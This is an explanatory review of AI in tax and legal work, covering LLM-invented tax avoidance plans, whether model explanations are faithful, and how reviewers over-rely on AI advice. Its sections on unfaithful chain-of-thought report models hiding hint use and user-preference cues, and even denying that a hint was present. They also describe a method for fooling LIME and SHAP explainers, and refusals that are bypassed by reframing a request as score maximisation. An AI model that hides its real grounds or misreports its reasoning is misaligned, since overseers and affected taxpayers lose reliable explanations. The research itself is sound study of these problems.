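The plan for the common trust fund came with a plain-English explanation that lets a reader follow each step and see which provision it relies on. But the researchers still needed an expert to do time-consuming legal research to determine whether the plan would work, and more research to find out whether it was new. A faithful account of the model's internal calculation would not have saved them much of that work, because the open questions were about the law.

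Language models can also judge a strategy more favorably when given a written argument for it. When the team repeated the test on the 36 original strategies with the expert's legal analysis included, the number that claude-4 rated correct rose from 22 to 33, and the number for o3 rose from 26 to 29. At least some of these changes were probably for the worse, because the IRS has publicly rejected most of the strategies and the expert claimed only that they arguably succeed.

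Gemini-2.5 instead fell from 31 to 27. Its assessment of the analysis had been the most sceptical, but some of its objections were nonsense. For example, it failed to account for the rule that a US company pays no tax on dividends from its wholly owned US subsidiary.

A language model can now invent a tax plan for almost nothing, but checking the plan still means paying a tax lawyer. Practitioners already complain about this difference. *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* (Farris, 2026), an opinion article in the accounting press, describes accountants who have to find the flaws in AI-generated tax ideas before their clients get into trouble with them.

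### Newer models

The Shelter Check results appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but they cover models from 2024 and 2025. No one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models, so the scores don't measure what today's models can do.

The nearest recent evidence is Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which tests 18 models on research questions that a corporate tax department might ask. The models can search the web and look up statutes. Tax professionals wrote a checklist for each question, averaging about 24 items, and an answer scores zero if it misses any item marked as essential. In September 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77.6% and met every item on the checklist for 49.2% of the questions.

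Calculation was the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 88%. No model scored above 71% on disputes and precedent, which includes working out which rulings apply and is probably the category closest to judging a strategy. A language model graded the answers against an expert's checklist. The weak correlations above are less of a concern here, because this kind of grading is more like the fill-in-the-blank task, where a model's grades were close to a human's.

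One published question is about how New York and California treat a particular tax credit. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero on it, and eleven of those made the same basic mistake about New York. The twelve included Claude Opus 5 and GLM 5.3, which ranked second and third overall. The top three models' answers averaged around 2,400 to 2,800 words, about four times as long as the experts' answers, so a reviewer has more to check.

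These scores suggest that current models can do much of the research behind a tax strategy. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can invent a plan, or reject one that someone has subtly altered so that it fails. One of the most demanding tasks in *TaxPraBen* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, is to propose tax plans for companies and calculate the savings. Agreement bias may well have shrunk since 2025. In the original study, the reasoning models showed less of it than llama-3.3 did, although claude-4's 20 approvals make it hard to assume steady improvement.

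### Who gets to use it

A tool that finds tax loopholes for a government can also find them for taxpayers. The 2022 proposal borrowed terms from computer security, where white-hat hackers report flaws and black-hat hackers exploit them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues worried that large accounting and law firms would find the loopholes first, since they can afford the computing power more easily than academics or the IRS.

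Unreliable verification probably hurts the government more than it hurts firms that sell tax plans. A tax authority that wants to close loopholes has to find the real ones among hundreds of false alarms. A firm needs only a few plans it can sell, and it already employs people who can check them. Some clients will also accept a plan that is merely viable and hope nobody audits them, despite the risk of penalties.

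The researchers released five of the 36 strategies. They withheld the rest to keep them out of the training data of future models, where they would spoil the test, and away from people who would use AI to help taxpayers cut their bills. They shared all 36 with researchers at the IRS and offer access to others who work against tax abuse and sign a data use agreement.

Withholding the 31 files is a reasonable but limited precaution. The code is public, and so are the full prompt and response for the new strategy. A large firm could run the same code on schemes from its own files. The precaution mostly keeps outsiders from using the hours of expert work that went into the 31 files.

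Safeguards inside the models may not help much either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on rule systems, models often refused when asked outright for loopholes. When asked for the highest score under the same rules, they almost never refused, and they produced loopholes. When the main model later reviewed its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. Finding loopholes also doesn't require a large commercial model. After the same training, a freely downloadable model with four billion parameters rediscovered the loopholes behind 52% of the historical fixes.

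A tax authority could use the same abilities to defend against tax avoidance. *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, an MIT thesis by Bhattacharya, sets two language models against each other. One plans transactions that lower tax without arousing suspicion, and the other acts as the auditor.

In 2022, Blair-Stanek and colleagues also proposed requiring taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers had found with AI tools unavailable to the general public. The proposal excluded public tools so that it wouldn't cover everyone who uses a legal database or a spreadsheet. But o1-preview was publicly available when it produced the common trust fund plan, so a taxpayer who got the plan from it would not have had to report it under this rule.

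## Do the explanations these systems give show how they reached their answers?

The explanations these systems give often do not show how they reached their answers. A system can reach the right legal answer on grounds that no lawyer would accept, and the usual methods of explanation reveal only some of these cases. The prose explanations that language models give for their own answers often leave out something that influenced the answer.

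### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One of the clearest demonstrations is more than thirty years old. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital and trained neural networks to decide who qualified. Because he had written the rules himself, he could check whether the networks had learned them. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

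- be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man)
- have paid contributions in four of the last five years
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient

Each network trained on 2,400 invented claims, half of them valid. Each claim had 64 facts, 52 of them irrelevant. On 2,000 new claims, the three networks got between 98.75% and 99.25% right.

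Bench-Capon then took claimants who met all the other conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks granted the benefit at almost any age, to men and women alike. Age had some effect on the third network's decisions, but its age thresholds were far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. The distance condition had no effect on the decisions of any of the networks.

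The networks could ignore two of the six conditions and still score well because an invalid claim usually failed several at once. Of every 1,200 invalid claims, 200 were designed to fail each condition, and each claim also had a roughly even chance of failing any other condition. A network that tested only four conditions would therefore catch the 800 claims designed to fail those four. Each of the other 400 had about a one-in-16 chance of passing all four, so the network would miss about 25 of them. With 25 mistakes in 2,400 claims, its accuracy would be almost 99%.

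On claims that failed only one condition, the networks' accuracy dropped to between 72% and 77%. Bench-Capon retrained them on claims of this kind, and two of the three learned successfully. Those two got the five-year difference between men and women right, although they still granted the benefit about 15 years too early. But their scores on the original test hardly changed (99.25% and 99.00%), so only someone who already knew the rules could have told which networks reasoned better.

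Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and more data. They also built separate tests for the age and distance conditions, in which each claim succeeds or fails on that condition alone. The networks with one hidden layer scored as follows:

| Training claims | Ordinary test | Claims that fail only one condition | Age test | Distance test |
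|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, often failing several conditions | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, often failing several conditions | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400, failing only one condition | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, failing only one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half the claims in the distance test are valid, so a program that granted every claim would score 50%. Choosing better examples helped much more than collecting twenty times as many, but a developer has to know the rules to choose those examples.

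The researchers found the same problem with a real statute, the Dutch law on compensation for wrongful acts. They reduced it to five conditions and ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about a third of the possible cases, were 98% to 99% accurate on the ordinary test. One condition is that the act can be imputed to the defendant. When only this condition failed, the defendant owed nothing, but the network with three hidden layers still predicted a duty to pay 87.5% of the time.

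A computer program generated all of these cases, and real ones may be more helpful. Bench-Capon pointed out that people with no chance of getting a benefit rarely apply, so rejected claims might fail on only one or two conditions. He warned against relying on this, since it assumes that claimants understand the rules.

### What attribution scores measure

In 1993, Bench-Capon also tried to find out which facts his network relied on by running it backwards, from the answer to the facts. The method picked out most of the relevant facts, but it ranked two irrelevant ones above the claimant's sex and didn't identify distance as relevant. Distance counts for or against a claimant depending on whether the patient is staying in hospital, so on average it seems not to matter.

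The two most common methods today, SHAP and LIME, are forms of feature attribution. Both vary a model's inputs and record how the output changes, so they work on any model without access to its inner workings.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the prediction. For input i out of n inputs, the score is

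φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in output when input i is added. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs are added one at a time in random order.

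Suppose an audit model gives a taxpayer a base risk of 0.10 when it knows nothing about her. If it knows only that she filed late, the risk is 0.20, and if it knows only that she runs a cash business, the risk is 0.30. With both facts, the risk is 0.60. The two facts can arrive in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half:

| Order | Late filing adds | Cash business adds |
|---|---|---|
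| Late filing, then cash business | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cash business, then late filing | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The scores add up exactly (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60), but they are easy to misread. Filing on time would have lowered the taxpayer's risk to 0.30, but she might conclude from the late-filing score of 0.20 that it would have fallen only to 0.40. The score is smaller than the actual drop because late filing counts for more in a cash business, and the formula splits that extra risk between the two facts.

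The scores show only how the two facts changed the system's output. Neither score provides a legal ground, since running a cash business is lawful and a late return may be accurate.

LIME makes many altered copies of the taxpayer's record, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model for records close to hers. With equal weight on all four combinations of the two facts, the best fit also gives 0.20 for late filing and 0.30 for the cash business, although the sum then predicts a risk of 0.55 instead of the model's 0.60. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If it ignored the copy that differs in both facts, the scores would be 0.30 and 0.40. LIME can therefore give different explanations for the same model and taxpayer, depending on how someone defines "close".

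SHAP scores are usually approximations too, because the exact formula requires an output for every combination of inputs, and the 64 facts in the welfare claims have about 18 quintillion combinations.

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested whether these methods reveal a network's wrong reasons. They ran SHAP on 500 welfare claims and checked the results against a sample of LIME explanations. SHAP exposed the wrong reasons in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims. The claimant's sex and the type of patient were not among the 20 most influential facts, and distance scored about as low as the irrelevant facts.

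For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary claims, distance and type of patient had high attribution scores, as they should under the rules, but the network got only 64% right on the distance test. It had learned that distance matters, but not how it affects a claim. An expert who saw only the attribution scores would have had no reason to suspect the problem, since the only relevant fact with a low score was the claimant's sex, which matters only between the ages of 60 and 65.

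### A fraud detector in Buenos Aires

In *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain* (2024), Górski, Kuźniacki and colleagues tried these methods on a prototype fraud detector they built with the Buenos Aires tax authority. The team, which included lawyers and computer scientists, wanted to know whether the explanations would meet the legal duty to give reasons.

The authority supplied 6,465 anonymised cases, 612 of them labelled fraudulent, about a tax on business turnover. Each case recorded nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether the taxpayer's labour costs were out of line with its sales, or whether it had claimed excess deductions. Two of the nine never varied, so they were useless for prediction. About half of the cases had missing data, and the researchers treated "unknown" as a third answer. A case was labelled fraudulent if the turnover the taxpayer declared for a quarter differed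 from the assessed amount by more than 10%, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish intent.

The data could not support an accurate detector, because many cases were identical in every recorded fact and differed only in whether there was fraud. Górski and colleagues generated 1,300 synthetic cases with similar patterns and trained nine types of model on them. Eight of the nine were between 59% and 66% accurate. The test set contained 150 honest cases and 45 fraudulent ones, so a program that classified every case as honest would have been 77% accurate. A typical version of the neural network caught 24 of the 45 frauds and wrongly flagged 45 honest cases. The researchers wanted a realistic basis for comparing explanations, rather than the best possible detector.

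They explained the neural network with SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a set of facts that is enough to fix the prediction whatever the other facts are. The researchers also examined three models that people can read directly. Two of the lawyers graded each explanation from one to three plus signs on whether a taxpayer could understand it, and again on how much it would help her contest the result. The table adds the two grades together:

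| Method | What it produced | Plus signs out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule list | A list of if-then rules, each with a probability of fraud | 6 |
| LIME | A 51% probability of fraud, with the facts for and against | 5 |
| Decision tree copied from the neural network | A path of yes-or-no questions | 5 |
| SHAP for one taxpayer | The facts that pushed the prediction up or down | 4 |
| SHAP for all taxpayers | A ranking of the facts by average influence | 3 |
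| Anchors | Five facts that together lead to a prediction of fraud | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | Three altered versions of the case that the network would clear | 3 |
| Logistic regression coefficients | A numerical weight for each possible answer | 2 |

The counterfactuals show that a statement can be true of a model and still be far from a legal reason. In the researchers' example, the network would have cleared the taxpayer if data on the taxpayer's deductions had been missing. That may describe the network accurately, but no tax authority could give it as a ground for its decision.

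The lawyers on the team found the raw outputs incomprehensible, even those of the models that are supposed to be readable, so the technical authors wrote plain-language descriptions. This extra step can introduce mistakes. The description of the decision tree's path states that the taxpayer had not declared an incorrect rate, but the case record shows that it had.

The Bayesian rule list got the highest grade for its explanation but was by far the least accurate model, at 31%. It caught 43 of the 45 frauds but also flagged 132 of the 150 honest cases. Its faults are at least easy to see. A taxpayer who matched none of its rules got a 98.1% probability of fraud, and her lawyer could object to that without a technical expert. For ordinary use, the decision tree copied from the neural network looks more promising, since it was almost as accurate as the network (65% and 66%). The researchers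 observe that if a readable model performs as well as a black box, there may be little reason to use the black box.

Górski and colleagues explain that a tax authority must state the facts and law behind its decision clearly and precisely, and that the statement must reflect its real motives. They think an explanation of a model can't justify a decision by itself, but officials who use the model are unlikely to meet this duty without one, because their only reason would be the model's output. They concluded that LIME did best among the post-hoc methods but still fell short of the minimum for direct use in tax decisions, mainly because taxpayers would find its explanations too hard to understand.

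The study did not test whether any of the explanations were faithful, partly because tax is adversarial. A tax authority has an interest in explanations that make its decisions look good, and research on this sort of manipulation was still at an early stage.

### A model built to hide its grounds

Górski and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can deliberately deceive users by building a model whose real grounds neither LIME nor SHAP reveals.

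The trick exploits the altered records that these methods create. Changing facts at random produces odd combinations, such as a café with a shipyard's payroll. An agency that wants to select taxpayers by postcode can train a second model to tell these records from real returns. Its system can then score returns by postcode when they look real and by an innocent rule, such as low card takings, when they look artificial. Most of the records behind the explanation are artificial, so the explanation will attribute the scores to card takings, although every real taxpayer's score depends on her postcode.

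Researchers have been working on better sampling methods to make this harder. The result doesn't show that any tax authority has done it. But a taxpayer who receives attribution scores from the agency that built the model can't rule it out from the scores alone, and would need someone independent to test the model on real returns.

### Planted hints and written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning can be part of how it reaches an answer, because the model usually writes the reasoning first and each new word depends on the text so far. This might make the reasoning seem more trustworthy than attribution scores. But the model may also favour an answer from the start, because of factors that never appear in the text, and then write an argument that leads to it.

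To test this, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In a tax version, the hint might be that the client is sure she can deduct the cost of her car.

In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reasoning models' explanations disclosed their use of a hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models even wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although they used it to answer. Reasoning models' explanations still seem to be more faithful than those of other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison that found a substantial difference, but the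 comparison used only one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

The hint test is narrow, since a model that mentions one planted hint may still leave out other influences. Researchers also test the reasoning directly by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting a mistake, and then checking whether the answer changes. If a model writes that a tax deduction depends on a particular fact, but gives the same answer after researchers alter that step, the step probably didn't affect the answer. *Lie to Me* reports that the results depend on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning, so nobody can certify a model as faithful for every use.

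### When the cue is in the file

Legal and tax software often gives a model access to documents such as emails, notes and earlier advice, so a preference can reach the model without the user stating it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026) on 15 models with public weights, including large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

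The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a user's preferences might influence the answer, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. They planted a cue about the user, for example that she is conservative, either in her message or in a document that the model had apparently fetched with a tool. The cue was either a plain summary ("explicit") or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the preference ("implicit").

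They counted the reasoning as faithful only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Mentioning the preference in passing was not enough. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 take the user's side, and in 30 of those 50 the reasoning states that decision. The rate of admission is then 60%, and the unreported share is 20 out of 100. In the researchers' notation,

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

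where CFR is the share of answers that follow the cue (0.50 here), VCR is the rate of admission (0.60) and UAR is the unreported share (0.20).

Overall, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the cue, depending on how the model received it. All 15 models disclosed this less often when the cue came from a fetched document than when it was in the user's message, although the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. All 15 also disclosed it less often when the cue was implicit. The gap remained when the researchers compared cues that the models had rated as about equally clear, so difficulty in reading the raw material doesn't seem to explain it.

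Instructions helped only some of the models. When Gema and colleagues told them to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between the unreported shares for documents and messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In some of the seven, it narrowed because the models reported cues in the user's message less often. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

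The researchers also asked another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to judge from the transcript how far an answer had been tailored to a preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the cue was in the user's message, seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02. When the cue was in a document, seeing the reasoning made no detectable difference.

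These results have limits. An answer can take the user's side for reasons other than the cue, although the researchers reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model took no firm side without the cue. A language model also judged whether the reasoning contained an admission. A second judge found more admissions for every model but confirmed the overall pattern. None of the 15 models was a leading commercial one. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users only a summary of their reasoning, which is further removed from whatever produced the answer than the full reasoning is.

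The scenarios tested political, ethical and similar preferences and included no legal or tax questions. Still, an adviser should probably expect the same problem when she gives a model a client's whole file. If an email in the file shows that the client is counting on a deduction, the model may favour the deduction without mentioning the email.

### Testing legal reasoning directly

In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) tested whether models can weigh witnesses who contradict each other, a skill that lawyers need. A model is told that witnesses should be believed unless someone testifies that they are lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, the model should not believe Alice. If Charlie then says that Bob is lying, it should believe Alice again.

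A program can generate any number of these puzzles, with chains of any length and a known answer. GPT-4o-mini got 54% right on chains of up to 25 witnesses, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 52%. Even o1-preview, the only reasoning model in the test, made mistakes on the harder puzzles. All seven models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't measure current systems.

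The puzzles measure only whether the answers are right, but their method of changing one fact at a time could also test whether the written reasoning is faithful. Suppose a model writes that a client can deduct her spare room because she uses it only for work. A reviewer can change the facts so that her children also sleep there and ask again in a new conversation. If the model still allows the deduction, its first answer probably did not depend on exclusive use, even though it gave that as the reason.

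### When a sound argument is enough

An unfaithful explanation can still contain a sound legal justification. Bench-Capon's network would grant the benefit to a woman of 70 who meets all six conditions. The network doesn't use her age, but the decision is correct, and an official can justify it by going through the conditions one by one. The same network would grant the benefit to a woman of 40. An official writing the justification would discover the mistake at the first condition, which is age.

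The same reply applies to much tax advice. If a model argues for a deduction because the client wants it, and its stated reasoning leaves this out, the adviser can still check the argument against the law. If the law supports the argument, how the model reached it matters no more than Judge Hutcheson's hunch did.

But this depends on a reviewer who can find out what the law requires without the model's help. The official knows the pension age, but an adviser with an unfamiliar question may not know which authorities exist. If a model's answer is biased towards what the client wants, every case it cites may be real and relevant, and the fault may lie in the cases it left out. The adviser would have to redo the research to find them. She would also have to do so to check a judgment such as "about a 60% chance in court", because she can't derive it step by step from the cited authorities.

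The reply also fails when the law requires the real grounds for a decision. If an agency selects taxpayers by postcode but cites their card takings, it has not given its real grounds, even if card takings would have been a good reason.

It fails for a risk score too, because the score has no legal argument to check. If the model has learned the wrong pattern, the agency may notice only when the taxpayers change. The accuracy of Bench-Capon's networks fell from 99% to about 74% when the invalid claims began to fail on one condition instead of several, and their earlier results had not revealed the problem.

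## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong advice?

Some explanations help reviewers catch wrong advice, and others make them more likely to accept it. In experiments, people often followed a wrong recommendation that came with a plausible reason. They did better when the system showed arguments for and against several answers. There is some evidence that they also do better when the system points to evidence they can check quickly.

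A reviewer can fail by accepting wrong machine advice, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting correct advice. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a paper on the AI rules of the New York courts, describes good reliance with two rates: how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output. An adviser who signs everything her software drafts scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and one who rejects everything gets the reverse. An explanation is useful if it helps a reviewer tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

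### Choosing the right criminal provision

Under EU law, people can report illegal posts to an online platform, but they have to give reasons. On Facebook's German form, they pick the provision the post violates from a list of more than twenty. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a copy of this process and tested it on 450 lay people in Germany.

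Each participant went through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, calls to commit crimes, incitement to hatred or drug sales. To report a post, the participant chose a provision, wrote down the reasons and recommended what the platform should do.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 150. The first group had no AI help. The second saw one provision highlighted on the form, with a short rationale. The third saw no highlighted provision but could read arguments for and against the candidate provisions. This last design follows Tim Miller's 2023 proposal for "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to them.

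In both groups with AI help, the researchers made the advice right for one of the illegal posts and wrong for the other. The third group also received bad advice, on a form that gave stronger supporting arguments for the wrong provision and played down the alternatives.

| | One recommendation with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
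| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, the arguments for and against raised the share of correct choices by 28 percentage points. When it was right, the share was 4.7 points lower with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the researchers could not establish that the two designs were equally accurate to within five points. The arguments may therefore slightly reduce accuracy when the advice is good, in addition to taking an extra half minute.

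Some errors reduced accuracy much more than others. The most harmful were near misses, which were closely related provisions, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. The arguments for and against also helped most clearly with near misses. Other errors were too broad, and some were irrelevant, such as a provision on private photographs. Few tax advisers would need help to reject an irrelevant answer, but they probably face many near misses. For example, a model might treat a new roof as a repair, which the owner can deduct at once, when the law treats it as an improvement and spreads the deduction over years.

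Choosing a better provision did not lead people to write better reasons. Two trained raters scored the reasons from 1 to 5 on four scales, including how many required legal elements they covered, and found no reliable difference between any of the groups. The unaided group's average ratings were slightly but not significantly lower on all four scales, so the results don't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that a single recommendation with a rationale can make people's reasons worse than having no help. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the form may have raised every group's ratings, since it made everyone mark the legal elements and point to evidence. A tax adviser who picks the right answer with a machine's help may still write a weak opinion to support it.

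The participants' recommendations to the platform did not reliably improve either. When the advice was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw arguments for and against chose a severe response such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one recommendation, but the difference was not significant.

The paper gives no accuracy figure for the unaided group, so the experiment shows only that one kind of help works better than another when the AI is wrong, not that either is better than no help. It also can't show how many of the 54% who chose wrongly after a single bad recommendation would have chosen wrongly without it.

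### How often the AI has to be wrong

Whether arguments for and against are worth showing depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. As an illustration, suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases and the percentages from the experiment hold. The two designs then produce the same number of correct choices when

0.867(1 − e) + 0.460e = 0.820(1 − e) + 0.740e

The left side is the accuracy with a single recommendation. Solving the equation gives e = 0.047 / 0.327, or about 14%.

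| AI error rate | Correct with one recommendation | Correct with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| 14% | About 81% | About 81% |
| 30% | 74.5% | 79.6% |

The 14% threshold is rough because it depends heavily on the 4.7-point difference, which may be due to chance. If the true difference is zero, the arguments for and against do better at any error rate. If it is ten points, the threshold rises to 26%. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores the extra time.

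Real legal tools have often had error rates above the 14% threshold. Williams cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Current models are better and may well be below the threshold on routine questions, but this is less clear for hard tax questions. About half of the best model's answers on Vals AI's benchmark were incomplete, though not necessarily wrong.

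A system could show a single recommendation when a question is easy and switch to arguments for and against when it is difficult. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest switching when the model has low confidence or the user disagrees with it. But a model's reported confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI got 19 wrong, all with a confidence rating of 9 or 10. ChatGPT got seven wrong, four of them with a rating that high. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their ratings. Still, a system that relied on these ratings would have shown a single recommendation in many of the cases where the user most needed to see both sides.

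Waiting for the user to disagree has a different problem, because she has to form her own view first and a recommendation on the screen makes that harder.

### Why a good reason can mislead

People tend to stay too close to a starting point, such as a program's recommendation, which psychologists call anchoring. If a program classifies a payment as deductible advertising, the reviewer will probably ask whether it was for advertising but may not ask whether it was a gift to the owner's cousin. Arguments about several possible answers at least show her the alternatives.

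A smooth explanation can also make people feel that they understand a question better than they do. "The dinner is deductible because it served a business purpose" makes sense to anyone who has taken a client to dinner. But it leaves out any limit on the amount and any records the taxpayer must keep, and a reader who doesn't know about these won't notice they are missing. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which feature attribution or free-form explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

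Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that fluent, human-like text encourages lawyers and judges to defer to legal AI. The article is conceptual and doesn't test this on anyone. But in the experiments on tax strategies, claude-4 showed a similar tendency, accepting more of the strategies when they came with a written legal analysis.

An experiment needs to compare people who got wrong advice with people who got none to show that advice causes mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, made this comparison. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who saw none, whether the suggestion was a label alone or came with written reasoning or highlighted text.

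The same study compared experienced tutors with lay people recruited online. When they saw only a wrong label, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the lay people about 76%. When they saw only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. This is a reason not to assume that expertise protects professionals from being misled by written reasoning, though it doesn't prove that such reasoning cancels out the advantage of expertise.

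The cost of checking matters as well. A busy reviewer has to decide whether a check is worth her time. If p is her estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from an undetected mistake and c is the cost of the check, then checking makes sense when

p × L > c

If an adviser thinks an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost $4,000, a check that always finds the mistake is worth $200 to her. That is an hour of her time if she values it at $200 an hour, so she will spend ten minutes reading a cited ruling but not three hours redoing the research.

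An explanation can change how long a check takes or how risky the reviewer thinks it is to skip one. A link to the right paragraph makes checking quicker, so she checks more. A persuasive rationale lowers her estimate of the risk. If that estimate falls from 5% to 1%, a check is worth only $40, or 12 minutes of her time, even though the advice is no more reliable. Arguments against the answer may raise her estimate and give her a reason to look further.

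Williams describes an extreme case in which a lawyer has to verify everything a tool produces, so checking may use up most of the time the tool saved. Other writers call this the verification-value paradox.

### When the evidence is close at hand

The best evidence that explanations can help in a legal task comes from debt collection lawsuits in Los Angeles. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff. Staff attorneys first have about four minutes to check that the claim meets more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, and that the court should have awarded less in 10%.

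The researchers then built an assistant that uses language models to check each requirement, such as whether the plaintiff sued within the four-year time limit. It makes a recommendation, cites the supporting quotations or tables, and highlights them in the original court filing. The files average about 55 pages, but a reviewer who doubts the date of the last payment can look at the highlighted line instead of searching the whole file.

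In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. They gained the most on requirements that needed a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

The study compared the complete assistant with no assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the recommendations. If a tool is usually right, people who follow it blindly will also become more accurate. The students also had more time than court staff do. Worledge and colleagues consider their test conservative for this reason, since rushed reviewers have more to gain from help. But a reviewer with four minutes per case may stop opening the citations.

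An earlier experiment they describe comes closer to isolating the effort of checking. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlighting or an AI summary. Highlighting cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This may be because readers can use a highlighted passage directly but have to compare a summary with the original before they can trust it.

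Highlighting doesn't always help people catch mistakes, though. In *AI Knows Best?*, it had no notable effect on overreliance. Highlighting may work better when the answer, such as a payment date, is written on the page than when the reader has to judge what the page means.

Explanations of this kind also don't need to be faithful to the model's reasoning. If the highlighted line shows that the last payment was five years before the lawsuit, the claim is too late, regardless of why the model highlighted that line.

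A reviewer can find a misquoted source, which Williams calls an error of commission, by checking the source. If the tool missed a controlling case, an error of omission, its citations won't reveal the gap, and the reviewer has to redo the research. One New York judge identified such omissions as a major problem with AI-generated filings, which often ignored controlling decisions from the state's own appellate courts.

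Omissions are easier to find in a debt collection file than in tax research. If the assistant reports that a sworn declaration is missing, a reviewer can confirm this by reading all 55 pages of the file. An adviser checking whether a contrary tax ruling exists has no fixed set of documents to read through.

### How students, lawyers and lay users check

Outside experiments, there is more evidence on how people say they check legal AI than on how well they check it. John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India, and 52.6% said they only "sometimes" cross-checked AI output. Nearly four in five had seen a made-up case citation. Those who had seen several scored 4.2 out of 5 on how often they verified citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none.

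The researchers suggest that students may start checking after a bad experience. But students who check more will also find more fakes, so the checking may come first. The survey also didn't show students any wrong answers, so it didn't measure whether they would have spotted the chatbots' confident mistakes about contract law. Perplexity, for example, invented a seven-day period to fix a breach of contract, when the law required 30 days' written notice. A student would have to look up the statute to catch that mistake, because a seven-day period sounds plausible.

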